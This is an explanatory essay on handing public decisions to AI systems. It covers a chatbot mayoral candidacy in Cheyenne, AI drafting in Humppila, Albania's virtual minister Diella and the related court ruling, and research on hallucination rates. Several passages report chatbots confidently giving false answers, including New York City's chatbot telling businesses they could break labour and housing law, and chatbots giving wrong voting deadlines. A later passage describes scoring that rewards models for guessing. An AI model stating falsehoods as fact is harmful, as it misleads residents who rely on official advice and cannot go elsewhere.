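# Delegating Public Decisions to AI Systems: Reliability, Hacking, Shutdown, Dependence and Whether Politics Can Be Automated

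## What it means to hand a public decision to an AI

In 2024 Victor Miller, who worked at the public library in Cheyenne, Wyoming, ran for mayor promising that a chatbot would make the mayor's decisions. He named it VIC, for Virtual Integrated Citizen. According to *The rise and fall of America's AI mayoral candidate* (Thier, 2024), he offered to serve as its "meat avatar", the human who would carry out its choices.

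A public decision uses governmental authority to bind people or spend public money, such as granting a building permit, issuing a parking fine, closing a school, or setting the yearly budget. Delegation here means letting an AI system do some or all of the deciding. A clerk who asks a chatbot to tidy up a memo has delegated something, and so has a city that lets the chatbot set the budget, but a decisive argument against what the city did may have no force against what the clerk did.

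### How a chatbot turns a question into an answer

A chatbot is a program that answers in ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a huge set of numbers that a company has adjusted by training on vast amounts of text until the model predicts well what text comes next. Further training rewards the sort of answer that people want from an assistant.

Suppose a council member asks a chatbot whether the city may close a street for a market. The software combines the AI company's standing instructions, the instructions of whoever set up the chatbot, any attached documents, and the question into one long text. It cuts this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. The software picks a likely token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text, repeating this until the answer is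 complete. Many models write out their working before the answer, and many can call on other programs, such as a search engine, whose results are added to the text. An AI agent runs this same process in a loop with wider permissions, so it can open files, write a document, check the result and carry on for many steps without a person prompting each one.

This procedure doesn't guarantee that the text includes the city's street by-law. If someone attached the by-law, or a search found it, the model can work from the actual wording. Otherwise the answer depends on patterns learned in training and may be fluent but false, which is usually called hallucination. The software also tends to pick among the likely tokens partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers when asked twice.

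Most chatbots run on computers owned or rented by the vendor, the company that supplies the model. A city sends its question and documents over the internet and gets text back. The vendor can retrain the model, replace it with a newer one, rewrite its instructions or close the account, and the city may notice only because the answers change. A city can avoid this by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines, but it then has to run and update the system itself. Miller faced this choice during the campaign. OpenAI, whose model powered VIC, cut off access in June 2024 because its terms prohibited political campaigning. Miller named Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, as the fallback, but Thier reports that Miller eventually rebuilt VIC on OpenAI's service. If VIC had won, its decisions would have depended on instructions that Miller could rewrite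 and a model that OpenAI could withdraw.

### Four degrees of delegation

An AI system can advise, it can draft, it can decide subject to a person's sign-off, or it can decide alone.

Advice is the mildest form of delegation. The papers for one Cheyenne council meeting ran to 422 pages, Miller said in WRTV's *Wyoming man tries making AI Mayor of Cheyenne*. A council member is taking advice if they ask a chatbot to summarize papers like these and give the arguments against each proposal, then read the pages that matter and vote as they see fit. The chatbot still has some influence, because the council member may never consider a point that the summary leaves out.

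Humppila, a Finnish municipality of about 2,000 people with money troubles, is a well-documented case of using AI for drafting. By September 2026 its council had abolished the posts of administrative director and technical director and saved €150,000, according to Maaseudun Tulevaisuus' *Humppila korvasi kaksi johtajavirkaa tekoälyllä*. The proposal came from Minna Ylikännö, the municipal manager (some foreign reports call her the mayor), who heads the administration under the municipal board. Леви's *Официальных полномочий нейросети не передавали*, in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reports that several employees took over the technical director's duties, while Ylikännö took on the administrative director's and uses AI agents to help with draft decisions, contracts and tender papers. This arrangement is more modest than the headlines about AI replacing two directors suggested. Annexes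 to the municipality's administrative rules took a day to write, which Ylikännö thought might otherwise have taken months alongside other work.

The software received no formal powers. Under those administrative rules, Humppilan kunta's *Hallintosääntö* (2026), the manager prepares matters for the board, presents them there, and is responsible for how the municipality uses AI and manages its risks. But with both director posts gone, the person who asks for a draft more often also checks it and recommends it to the board, so fewer people may read it critically before it gets there. Finland's deputy parliamentary ombudsman, who oversees the legality of what authorities do, has opened an inquiry into which tasks Humppila gives to AI and who is responsible for the results. Demokraatti's *Tutkinta käyntiin* (2026) notes that the ombudsman does not suspect wrongdoing.

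Elsewhere, explicit rules let officials draft documents with AI but require them to check the results. Under guidelines in the Finnish town of Kuhmo, Microsoft's Copilot may draft a memo, but the official is responsible for its content and must approve it before it goes out. In Berdsk, in Siberia, officials may draft letters and press releases on a state AI platform but must check them before publishing.

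Sign-off goes a step further because the machine now produces the outcome. A town that gives grants to sports clubs could have a model read each application, apply the council's criteria, and mark it "award" or "refuse" with reasons. An official would then approve the batch or send it back. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (Caputo, 2025) suggests a similar arrangement for setting the thresholds at which an AI developer must test its systems for danger. An AI could do much of the technical work, while an accountable person might still decide whether to accept or reject the proposed threshold.

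If there is no official and the letters go out automatically, the model makes the decision alone. A club would then deal with a person only if it appealed.

The degree of delegation depends on what the person actually does. Miller's plan was formally sign-off, since Miller would have held the office and signed the documents. But Miller also said, in Wyoming Public Media's *Wyoming man seeks to make artificial intelligence the mayor of Cheyenne* (2024), that the chatbot would run the office independently of Miller's own feelings or wishes. Someone who promises in advance never to refuse the AI's decisions provides no check on them, and an official who has half a minute for each grant file provides little more.

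### Automation by written rules

Public authorities have automated some decisions for years. Finnish authorities make millions of decisions a year without human involvement, according to Siivonen (2023) in *Virkavastuu automaattisista hallintopäätöksistä*, a thesis on officials' liability for automated decisions. Finland has since adopted a law requiring such decisions to come from rule-based automation, meaning software that applies rules people wrote in advance.

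A program might calculate a day-care fee as a percentage of household income above a threshold, up to a cap. Identifiable people chose the percentage, the threshold and the cap, and so decided which families should pay how much. A parent who doubts the bill can redo the arithmetic. If officials instead ask a language model to set a fair fee for the same family, it has to settle what "fair" means in this case before it can produce a number, and nobody has written that down. The officials have then handed over discretion, the room that law leaves an official to choose between lawful outcomes.

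Finnish law makes roughly this distinction. Oikeusministeriö's *Tekoälyn hyödyntäminen hallintomenettelyssä* (2025), which sets up a Ministry of Justice study of AI in administrative procedure, explains that current law allows automated decisions by systems that follow predefined rules and conditions without autonomous reasoning. The ministry adds that, in practice, the law is understood to bar an AI system that operates more or less autonomously from resolving a matter. A language model therefore may not decide a case alone. This could change, because the government has promised in its programme to enable automatic decisions made with AI. The study, which runs to the end of 2027, is meant to determine the legal conditions and whether the statutes need amending.

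The boundary is less clear in practice than in law. A model with strict orders to apply a fee table does little more than a calculator, if it obeys. And a programmer who turns a vague statute into code makes choices that the legislature never made. Still, the success of tax calculators doesn't show that a chatbot is fit to be mayor, because the calculator itself doesn't make choices.

### The case for AI government

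The argument for handing public decisions entirely to an AI starts from a premise few people would dispute, that officeholders have their own interests and limited attention. They want to be re-elected, they have friends and relatives, and they get tired and don't read everything. In the concession statement, Miller spoke of moving past "the constraints of human bias and self-interest in public office". The idea for the campaign came from a city policy that Miller said conflicted with the law. Miller reasoned that an AI that knew the entire legal code would not have written that policy.

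An AI avoids these limits only in part. It can take in all 422 pages before the vote, which is a real advantage over a part-time council, but it can read only what somebody has written down and supplied. Caputo points out, in discussing American agencies, that the people a decision affects often have local knowledge that the agency lacks, which is one reason agencies must take public comments. An AI also has no relatives who could profit from a decision and no career to protect, but it can still reflect its makers' leanings. Miller expected this, and told Thier that models like VIC's tend to lean a little left.

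The third premise is that public decisions would improve if these human limits were gone. Some plainly would, such as awarding a contract to a friend or adopting a policy that nobody checked against the statute. Others would stay as hard as before. Even when every council member has read every page and none stands to gain, a council can split over closing a school because its members care about different things.

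Even if all the argument's premises are true, they show at most that an AI would make better decisions. To conclude that an AI should decide, one must also hold that the quality of decisions settles who has the right to make them, which is a question of legitimacy, and that full delegation is better than more limited forms.

In *Algorithm v. Algorithm*, the lawyers Coglianese and Lai (2022) observe that government already runs on algorithms of a kind, namely human judgment and the legislative, judicial and administrative procedures that combine many people's judgments. These also fail, and they are far from transparent. People forget, tire and show bias. An official considering a digital system therefore needs to know whether it would work better than the present arrangement, because its imperfection alone doesn't decide the matter. In *Assessing Automated Administration*, they add that the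 limits of human judgment in public administration have at times led to major tragedies.

This answers many quick objections. Critics often complain that nobody can see why a machine-learning system reached its result, but the law professor Aziz Huq doubts that people's reasons are any easier to see (his work is discussed in The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, 2024). Sunstein and Gaffe write in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (2024) that algorithms generally forecast better than people and choose better means to a specified goal, though people often still prefer a human decision-maker. Caputo cites research on bail suggesting that algorithms may improve on biased or inattentive judges, and notes that an algorithm's fault, once found, is often easier to correct than a person's. Caputo adds that the same body of research documents systems that copy bias, invade privacy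 and entrench inequality.

This goes some way towards supporting a chatbot mayor, but it applies to tasks with a "specified goal". In a bail case, the law already sets out what the judge should predict, such as whether the defendant will return to court, and anyone can later check whether the defendant did. A mayor often has to choose the goal, and no later event shows whether a city was right to prefer a library to a lower tax. Coglianese and Lai also favour case-by-case decisions over wholesale replacement. They want officials to ask whether a task meets the preconditions for successful machine learning and whether the system would demonstrably improve on the status quo.

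The comparison also helps the sceptic. If the standard is the best available alternative, an AI that decides alone should be compared with a politician who has the same AI as an adviser or drafter, roughly Ylikännö's position in Humppila, rather than with an unaided politician who has one evening to read 422 pages. The politician with an AI gets most of the benefit in reading and writing, and the board can still question that person and the council can still dismiss them. Nothing in Miller's premises shows that full delegation would be better than this arrangement, unless the person who makes the final decision does more harm than good.

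### Practical objections and objections in principle

Arguments against AI government are either practical or principled, and both kinds matter to a city's choice. A practical objection is one that better technology or arrangements could remove. For example, a more accurate model would at least partly answer the complaint that chatbots invent facts, a more secure model would do the same for the complaint that attackers can hack them, and a second supplier for the complaint that a vendor can switch them off. An objection in principle would hold even against a system that worked perfectly. If VIC never erred, could not be hacked and never went down, someone who says that the people of Cheyenne have a right to be governed by each other would still have the same objection.

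A complaint that seems practical can turn out to be one of principle. The complaint that a model favours one political side seems practical as long as engineers could correct the bias. But if every way of weighing the residents' interests already takes a side, the model has no neutral setting, and the complaint is one of principle.

Neither practical objections nor objections in principle are inherently stronger. A practical objection can be conclusive for a city that must sign a contract this year, since it will get this year's system, but the same objection may matter little in a few years. An objection in principle does not weaken as systems improve. However, elected bodies already delegate decisions to judges, agencies and experts whose work they cannot fully follow, so anyone who objects in principle to delegating a decision to a machine must explain why the objection does not also rule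 out delegating it to them.

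## Whether an AI can hold office

Most public powers belong to an office, such as mayor or minister, and the law determines who may hold it. An AI could be involved in three ways. Its name could appear on a ballot. It could hold the office itself, with the powers and duties of the post and the liability for misusing them. Or it could make the decisions while a person holds the office and signs the papers. Each can happen without the others, since a candidate may lose, ministers in many countries are appointed, and some mayors have done whatever a party boss told them. Victor Miller's campaign in Cheyenne raised all three possibilities. Albania's government raised the second and third in 2025, when it announced an AI minister.

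### The Cheyenne election

Accounts of Miller's candidacy papers differ. CNN's *Mayor AI* (2024) reported that Miller listed the chatbot's name to appear on the ballot, and Thier writes that VIC's name was originally there instead of Miller's. In *Statement on Laramie County ballot and Cheyenne mayoral candidate Victor Miller*, county clerk Lee (2024) wrote that the application named Victor Miller, a registered voter, as the candidate. Both accounts could be right if Miller ran in his own name but asked officials to print "VIC" on the ballot. Wyoming law leaves some room for this because a ballot may show the name a candidate is generally known by, such as Bill for William.

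Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state, learned of the candidacy from a complaint and wrote to the county clerk in June 2024. In Wyoming the municipal clerk, not Gray, certifies or rejects mayoral candidates, but the secretary of state's office must ensure that officials apply the election code uniformly. Gray told Thier that a candidate must be a "qualified elector", roughly a person entitled to vote, and that this means a real person.

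Lee's statement of 5 July settled that Miller would be on the ballot and VIC would not. VIC could not run because it was not a registered voter, and the nickname rule did not allow Miller to appear as VIC because people did not generally know him by that name. Miller had weakened his own case for using the nickname by repeatedly telling interviewers that he was the "meat avatar" and that VIC was something separate.

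The qualified-elector rule concerns what a candidate is, regardless of competence. A model that knew every line of Cheyenne's city code would still fail the test. The rule therefore neither supports the view that chatbots are too unreliable to govern nor answers Miller's claim that they would govern better than people do.

OpenAI shut down VIC because it was being used for political campaigning, and it also shut down the tools of a second AI candidate, according to CNN. The closure had little effect on Miller's campaign because the rebuilt VIC worked identically, Thier says. The ban also covered only campaigning, so OpenAI would have needed other grounds to object to a mayor who consulted the same model after the election.

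In the primary on 20 August 2024, Miller came fourth with 327 of 11,036 votes, or 3.0%. The incumbent, Patrick Collins, received 6,286 and advanced to the general election. David Karpf, who teaches media and public affairs at George Washington University, had called AI candidacies a gimmick and told CNN that no one would vote for a chatbot to run a city. Miller's 327 voters in effect did that, although the ballot listed him and not the chatbot. Gray concluded that the message had not resonated. Miller was encouraged, reasoning that most of his voters must be strangers because he had only a handful of family and friends. The result is weak evidence either way about demand for AI government. Some of those voters may have been protesting or joking, and other people who liked the idea may have preferred a candidate with a chance of winning.

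When conceding, Miller announced a new organisation, the Rational Governance Alliance. It aims to create a framework in which an AI takes full responsibility for the decisions of a public office, while people serve as the "legal and physical intermediaries" that current systems require.

Miller claimed to be the first person to put AI directly on the ballot, but others had promoted AI candidates before. Kayser-Bril's *AI avatars have been in politics for a decade* traces the idea to a 2017 petition to put Alisa, a virtual assistant from the Russian company Yandex, on the presidential ballot. There is no sign that its organiser tried to submit the candidacy. Researchers in New Zealand then introduced SAM, a chatbot they said would truly represent people's wishes, but the project went quiet in March 2018. Andrew Gray, a lawyer who promised to use an opinion-gathering program called Polis if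 elected to parliament, did get on a ballot in northern England and won 99 votes.

### An elected mayor who obeys a chatbot

If Miller had won the general election, he would have met the qualified-elector rule that Gray and Lee applied, since he was a registered voter and his name was on the ballot. He could have put every question to VIC and signed whatever it produced. Officials apply the rule when someone runs for office, and neither Gray nor Lee addressed how a mayor should make decisions afterwards.

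A legislature that wanted to close this gap would have to distinguish taking a chatbot's advice from obeying it, which is hard because a building permit looks the same whether the mayor thought it over or signed it because a chatbot approved it. A ban on consulting chatbots would prevent such obedience, but it would also stop a council member who only wants a summary of long papers. The legislature could instead require the mayor to give reasons, but a chatbot can write those too. Requiring a record of the questions and answers would be more effective, because residents could compare a year of the chatbot's recommendations with the mayor's decisions and see whether the mayor ever disagreed, although a mayor who always agreed could still reply that the advice was good.

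Miller told voters what he planned, and 97% of them chose someone else. A candidate who kept quiet about the same plan would have satisfied the qualified-elector rule without prompting a complaint, and voters would not have known about the plan. Undisclosed reliance on a chatbot is probably the more likely route to AI government in a small city, because it needs no campaign and no change in the law.

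The rule that VIC could not hold office would still have left Miller with the legal power to refuse its decisions, although he had campaigned on not using that power. VIC could not have gone to court to make him obey, and Miller would have remained answerable for what he signed. In the plan for the Rational Governance Alliance, the human officeholder is a formality that current systems require. But the requirement is also a safeguard, because it keeps someone in place who can refuse if the chatbot recommends something unlawful or absurd.

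### Albania's virtual minister

Albania's government gave an AI a ministerial title, which Miller could not do. Corruption explains much of the appeal. The European Union Institute for Security Studies (EUISS, 2025) reports that one in four users of Albanian public services admitted to paying a bribe in the previous 12 months, and that corruption is a key obstacle to the country's entry into the EU. Irregularities in public procurement, the buying of goods and services by public bodies, are a recurring complaint.

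In a typical tender, a public body publishes what it wants to buy and how it will judge offers. Companies submit bids, officials score them and award the contract, and losing companies can appeal. On 11 September 2025, Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama presented a cabinet that included an AI system called Diella. Reuters (2025) reported that Diella would manage and award all public tenders, and that Rama said it would help make them "100% free of corruption". Taken literally, this means an AI alone would decide who receives a large share of public money.

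The legal documents did not go as far as the announcement. A presidential decree of 12 September appointed Rama and, in the translation printed by Manila Bulletin (2025), gave him "the responsibility for the creation and functioning" of the virtual minister. When journalists asked President Bajram Begaj whether this violated the constitution, he did not describe the role as a ministerial post, according to CP24 (2025). A second decree, on 15 September, listed a cabinet of 16 members. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella was not among them, and that Article 100 of the constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, meaning a human being.

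Parliament met three days later. Rama gave the floor to a prerecorded video in which an avatar in traditional Albanian dress told members that it might not be human but was constitutional. Opposition members banged on their desks, and the session ended after 25 minutes. Fortune (2025) reported that they boycotted the vote on the cabinet's programme, which passed with 82 votes in the 140-seat chamber. The vote did not legally make Diella a minister, because the decree had not named it as one, but the title had a political effect. Artan Fuga, a professor of communications, told DW that the opposition found itself debating an avatar instead of the government's legitimacy or programme.

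Diella's documented work is much more modest than its title. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot that helped people use e-Albania, the state's online services portal. ABC Color's *Diella, la "ministra" de IA contra la corrupción, envuelta en un escándalo* (2026) reports that the National Agency for the Information Society (AKSHI) developed and runs it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI. The government's own description, which appears in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, credits Diella with 972,000 interactions by September 2025 and with a digital seal on 36,000 documents. Even if these figures are right, success at helping people find certificates is little evidence that Diella is fit to judge bids for a road.

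A month after the announcement, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role. According to EUISS, the government had by then repeatedly said that Diella would work under human supervision and that decisions would formally stay with elected officials. This is a large retreat from having Diella award every tender. In September 2026, Reida Kashta, the head of the Public Procurement Agency, told the Balkan Investigative Reporting Network that the project was still in development. ABC Color reported that the people in charge had only just finished drafting its technical specifications.

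Human ministers continued to make procurement policy. In an undated notice from the Media and Information Agency, *Inteligjenca artificiale në prokurimet publike, ministrja Ibrahimaj*, the economy minister Delina Ibrahimaj gives the autumn of the following year as the target for bringing AI into procurement. 24 Ore's *Më pak burokraci* reports that in November 2026, more than a year after Rama's announcement, the government used Diella to present a reform of centralised procurement in a video message. None of this coverage documents a contract that Diella awarded. Ilir Kristaqi, a digital expert in Tirana whom ABC Color quotes, considers Diella a standard electronic service with a human face and a name.

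### The charges against the agency's leaders

Albania's special anti-corruption prosecutors have charged the former director and deputy director of AKSHI, the agency that built Diella, with violating equal treatment in tenders and taking part in a structured criminal group, according to Albeu's *VIDEO/ Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. Prosecutors suspect them of using unlawful criteria to favour certain companies. They also allege that two other defendants pressured and intimidated competing companies into withdrawing their appeals so that the favoured companies would win.

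IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026), which summarises work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, adds an allegation of kickbacks that included cash hidden in wine boxes. Authorities have seized or frozen more than €40 million in assets. The allegations remain unproven, and in August 2026 prosecutors had not yet indicted any of the accused. The development of Diella was not among the suspect tenders, and a month later ABC Color found no indication that anyone had used Diella itself for wrongdoing.

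The case matters to Rama's promise even if every defendant is innocent, because the alleged methods would work just as well if an AI scored the bids accurately. If officials write the criteria to suit one company, an AI that applies them accurately will select that company. Threats that make a losing bidder drop an appeal come after the scoring, when the software has no influence. An AI could help where the problem is a bribed or biased scorer, but that is only one way to rig a tender.

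Kayser-Bril argues that Diella could even make corruption easier. Collusion between officials and a bidder is risky for both, but if a system that nobody can audit picks the winner, someone with access to its code or training data could favour a bidder and leave no trace. This objection holds only if the system is closed to inspection. IntelliNews notes that the government has said Diella's decisions will be auditable, but has not fully set out how Diella will oversee tenders. An AI might leave a better record than a committee does if independent auditors could examine the criteria, the scores and every change to the software. But if only AKSHI held that record, bidders would have to trust the agency whose former leaders now face the charges.

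### The Constitutional Court's decision

Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party asked Albania's Constitutional Court to strike the passages about Diella from both decrees. They argued the president had created a new ministerial structure and given the prime minister responsibilities that neither the constitution nor any statute provides for. They also said the decrees broke the constitutional rules on appointing ministers. The court dismissed the case on 8 October 2026 and published its reasons on 9 November.

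The majority's reasoning was largely procedural, and it did not rule on whether an AI minister would be constitutional. Radio Nacional (2026) gives the fullest account. Members of parliament can ask the court to review general rules without a concrete dispute. The majority found that the passages about Diella were not general rules, because they were addressed to one person, the prime minister, and did not by themselves create new powers or structures. The case might also have gone ahead as a dispute between state bodies over their powers. For that, the 39 members had to identify a constitutional power of their own that the decrees infringed, and the majority found that they had not.

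The remaining complaint was that Diella does not meet the requirements for a minister. The majority replied that the decrees did not appoint Diella to the Council of Ministers. It described Diella as an AI platform that cannot act independently and has no legal personality, meaning that it cannot hold rights and duties of its own. According to the passages quoted in *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), the rules on who can be a minister and which other posts a minister may not hold therefore do not apply to Diella.

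This reasoning is coherent but awkward, because the more clearly Diella is not a minister, the harder it is to challenge the government for presenting it as one. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented. They argued that the court should have examined the merits, because a minister must be a natural person who bears political and legal responsibility for decisions. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”, Kushtetuesja* (2026) reports that they also refused to treat the title as merely a political choice or a matter of image, since it conflicts with the laws on how the state administration and the Council of Ministers are organised.

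Much of the disagreement depends on whether the title changes anything. If it is only publicity, it has transferred no power and the majority had little to correct. Diella's record so far fits that view. The dissenters' concern would be stronger if people began to act on the title. For instance, a civil servant might hesitate to overrule a ranking that came from "the minister", or a losing bidder might not know whose decision to appeal against.

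A third judge agreed with the dismissal but not with the reasoning. This judge argued that the court should have stopped once it found that the decrees contained no general rules, because the members of parliament had not asked it to consider a dispute over powers or the eligibility of officials. Courts treat questions they have decided as closed, so a wider ruling could make it harder for someone to bring a better case later. The dismissal leaves the decrees in place but does not endorse them, as ATV's *Propao pokušaj razrješenja albanske AI ministarke* stressed when the court announced the outcome in October.

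The majority nevertheless set out general limits on the use of AI by public bodies. Powers belong to the bodies and officials that receive them from the constitution and statute, and using a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace those powers. Where an AI's results may affect people's rights or duties, its use needs a clear and foreseeable legal basis. Institutions must provide human oversight, cybersecurity, data protection and safeguards against discrimination, and they must be able to suspend the system if someone may have manipulated or compromised its data.

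The majority added that responsibility always stays with the body or official to whom the law gave the power. ABC Color had noted that the government never named a particular person as legally responsible for Diella's decisions, and the majority's principle partly fills that gap. Under this principle, if a ministry has the legal power to award a road contract and Diella ranks the bids, the ministry answers for the award and cannot blame the software. Rama's responsibility under the decrees covers the creation and functioning of the system rather than any particular contract.

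Lawmakers could remove the legal obstacles. Wyoming could rewrite its rules on candidates, and Albania could amend its constitution. Giving an AI legal personality would not be enough. A company has legal personality and can own property, sign contracts and defend a lawsuit, but it cannot run for mayor of Cheyenne because it is not a qualified elector. Lawmakers would have to decide that an officeholder need not be human, and then answer the dissenters' point that a minister must be someone who can bear responsibility.

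They could give an AI great influence over decisions without changing those rules. The majority described Diella as an instrument for processing procurement data faster and more efficiently, which leaves room for Diella to rank the bids and an official to award the contract. The official would hold the power and answer for its use, much as Miller would have done in Cheyenne. But EUISS warns that such a system will inevitably sort, prioritise and frame the information people use to decide, and will make countless small choices beyond direct political oversight. An official who sees only the top three bids in Diella's ranking can reject any of them, but is unlikely to notice if the best offer was ranked fourth.

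## Invented facts, repeated errors and the human check

If an official awards a road contract based on an AI's ranking, any mistakes in the ranking carry over to the award unless the official can spot them. How much this matters depends on how reliable such systems are, and reliability involves three separate properties: accuracy, consistency across similar cases, and the ability to flag answers that may be wrong so that a person knows which ones to check.

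A system can have one of these properties without the others. Suppose a benefits office must by law ignore student grants when it works out someone's income. A program that counts every grant is consistent but wrong about every student who has one. A model that correctly ignores grants nine times in ten is far more accurate, but two students with identical grants can get different decisions. If the model flagged the tenth case as uncertain, a clerk could catch the error.

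A language model can invent an answer even when told to reply only if it knows. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI and Georgia Tech, gives an example. In May 2025, the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday with that instruction. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong, with no sign of doubt.

### Why models state falsehoods

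A language model first learns from a huge body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that it would make errors even if every sentence in that text were true. Their proof compares two tasks, writing a true sentence and judging whether a given sentence is true.

Any language model can do the judging. It assigns a probability to every sentence, so one can count a sentence as "true" if its probability is above a certain threshold and "false" if it is not. The test is a pile of sentences, half of them true ones from the training text and half plausible falsehoods picked at random. A model that hardly ever wrote falsehoods would give them very low probabilities, and would therefore do well on this test. So a model that does badly on the test must also write falsehoods. The exact result is

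err ≥ 2 × err_judge − |V|/|E| − δ

where err is the share of the model's output that is false, err_judge is the share of sentences it misjudges, |V| and |E| are the numbers of true and false sentences, and δ measures how far the model's probabilities are off overall, which is usually little after this first stage of training.

For example, each person's birthday has one right answer and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is tiny. If the training text never gave a person's birthday, the model can't infer it from other people's birthdays and will misjudge whether a date is right about half the time. Doubling that rate gives about one, so nearly every date the model gives for such people will be false. A related result implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, a model just after this stage of training should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong.

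Models rarely misspell words because spelling has patterns. But much of the information a town hall works with, such as the fee for a skip permit or the date of a council resolution, is more like a person's birthday. It can't be worked out from other facts, and it may appear on only one page of one website.

None of this makes false statements unavoidable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would never make one. Further training could teach a model to decline to answer when it lacks the fact. Kalai and colleagues attribute the limited success of such training so far to the tests that developers compete on. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". On a test of 100 questions, a model that can answer 60 correctly scores 60 if it declines the other 40. If it guesses on those 40 and gets one in ten right, it scores 64 but also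 makes 36 false statements. Taking off a point for each wrong answer would cut the score with guessing to 28 and leave the score without guessing at 60. Kalai and colleagues therefore want developers to change how the main tests are scored, because adding a few tests for hallucination would leave the incentive to guess in place.

Training models further on people's ratings of the models' answers adds to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reports that raters often prefer a confident, fluent answer to a hedged one. Models trained this way overestimate how likely they are to be right. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes that raters also like answers that agree with them, which is worrying when a model advises someone who has already made up their mind.

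*The System Hallucination Scale* also cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that every language model will hallucinate on some inputs. The proof doesn't establish how often a model will err on parking permits, and no human clerk could answer every possible question either, so it matters less for a town hall than it may seem. More hopefully, the same survey of research reports that larger models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions, meaning that about 80% of the answers to which they give an 80% probability are right. So the model holds some information about its own uncertainty even when its prose sounds certain.

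Researchers have detected hallucinations by asking a model the same question several times, because invented answers tend to vary, as the three birthdays given for Kalai did. This method would not catch a fee that was correct until last year if the model still gives it every time.

### How often current models get facts wrong

The testing firm Artificial Analysis scores models roughly as Kalai and colleagues would like. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), launched in October, tests models on factual questions in fields that include law, health and business. A model gains points for a right answer, loses points for a wrong one, and neither gains nor loses any for declining to answer. Scores range from −100 to 100.

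Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the most right answers, 68%, but its net score was only 46, which implies that about 22% of its answers were wrong. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the best net score, 54. Its published scores imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong, and gave no full answer to the rest. A customer might reasonably call either model the more reliable one, but an office with staff who can look up what the model declines to answer should prefer Gemini, because a missing answer is easier to notice than a wrong one.

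Tom's Hardware, in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), took the score of 54 as a sign that even the best models are far from consistently reliable. That is true of recall, but the score doesn't prove it, because a model that answered 54 of 100 questions correctly and declined the other 46 would also score 54 without making a false statement. The questions are also hard, since Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy, and they test recall, whereas office work usually comes with a file to consult.

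Giving a model access to documents reduces hallucinations but still leaves many. Researchers in Switzerland and Germany built a test, HalluHard, from 950 opening questions on legal cases, medical guidelines, research and programming, each with two follow-up questions. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI models still hallucinate far too often* reports that the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5, hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and 30% with it. Newer models have replaced it, so those rates are out of date, but the results are still useful for seeing which errors remain after a search. On research questions, search cut the share of references that failed a check for existence from 38.6% to 7%, and the share of claims that the cited source did not support from 83.9% to 29.5%. An official who checks only that a cited statute exists would miss most of the remaining errors.

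Voting rules are a good test of how accurately chatbots give government information, because the rules have definite answers and differ from place to place. Innovating for the Public Good, a nonprofit, put real voters' questions to seven chatbots before the US midterm elections of November 2026. According to NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026), 13.9% of October's answers on voting logistics were wrong or outdated. Errors in 5.9% of answers could have misled a voter, for instance into missing a deadline. Asked when the election in Michigan's 4th congressional district was and how to vote, Claude gave registration deadlines that were later than the real ones.

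Accuracy depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude gave wrong or outdated answers to one in three voting questions, Copilot to one in four and ChatGPT to one in ten. Anthropic replied that some of Claude's safeguards may have been off because the researchers did part of the work through the interface for software developers, but the nonprofit had compared that interface with the ordinary website and found similar results. Microsoft said it had since improved Copilot's answers.

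Other tests from the same year found very different error rates. States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) found errors in 6.9% of Google AI's answers and 8.2% of ChatGPT's in autumn 2025, and none in 402 answers collected early in 2026. In May, Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reported a study by Forum AI in which nearly 36% of four chatbots' answers about elections had at least one factual error. The studies used different chatbots, questions and standards. States United covered three states in its second round and counted only claims that it could check against official sources. A government can't use any of these rates to predict how often a model will be wrong about its own permits or benefits. It has to test the model on its own cases, and again whenever the model changes.

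Despite States United's perfect score, 88.9% of ChatGPT's answers left out declared candidates when researchers asked who was running for governor. Such an answer could be useless to someone choosing between candidates, even if every name in it was right. ChatGPT did much better when asked where to vote, mentioning the state's election website in 88.2% of those answers, compared with 33.6% of the others. A chatbot doesn't have the voter's address, so the only sensible answer is to refer the voter elsewhere. An office would want the same behaviour wherever the model lacks a fact, and could get it through better arrangements for using the model as well as through a better model. For example, OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) announced that ChatGPT would show voting information from a partner organisation, Democracy Works.

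### The argument from error

The argument against letting models make public decisions rests on two premises. The first, which these measurements support, is that models make mistakes. The second is that mistakes in public decisions harm people who, unlike a shop's customers, cannot go elsewhere. Someone whose town refuses them a permit has no other town hall to apply to.

New York City's chatbot for business owners shows that even advice can do harm. The city launched it on Microsoft's cloud platform in October 2023 to explain its rules. Five months later, The Markup's *NYC's AI chatbot tells businesses to break the law* (2024) quoted a housing expert who called its information "dangerously inaccurate". According to the chatbot's answers, employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, shops could refuse cash and landlords could turn away tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers,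 all of which was illegal. If a business had followed the advice, people who had not asked for it would have lost money or a home.

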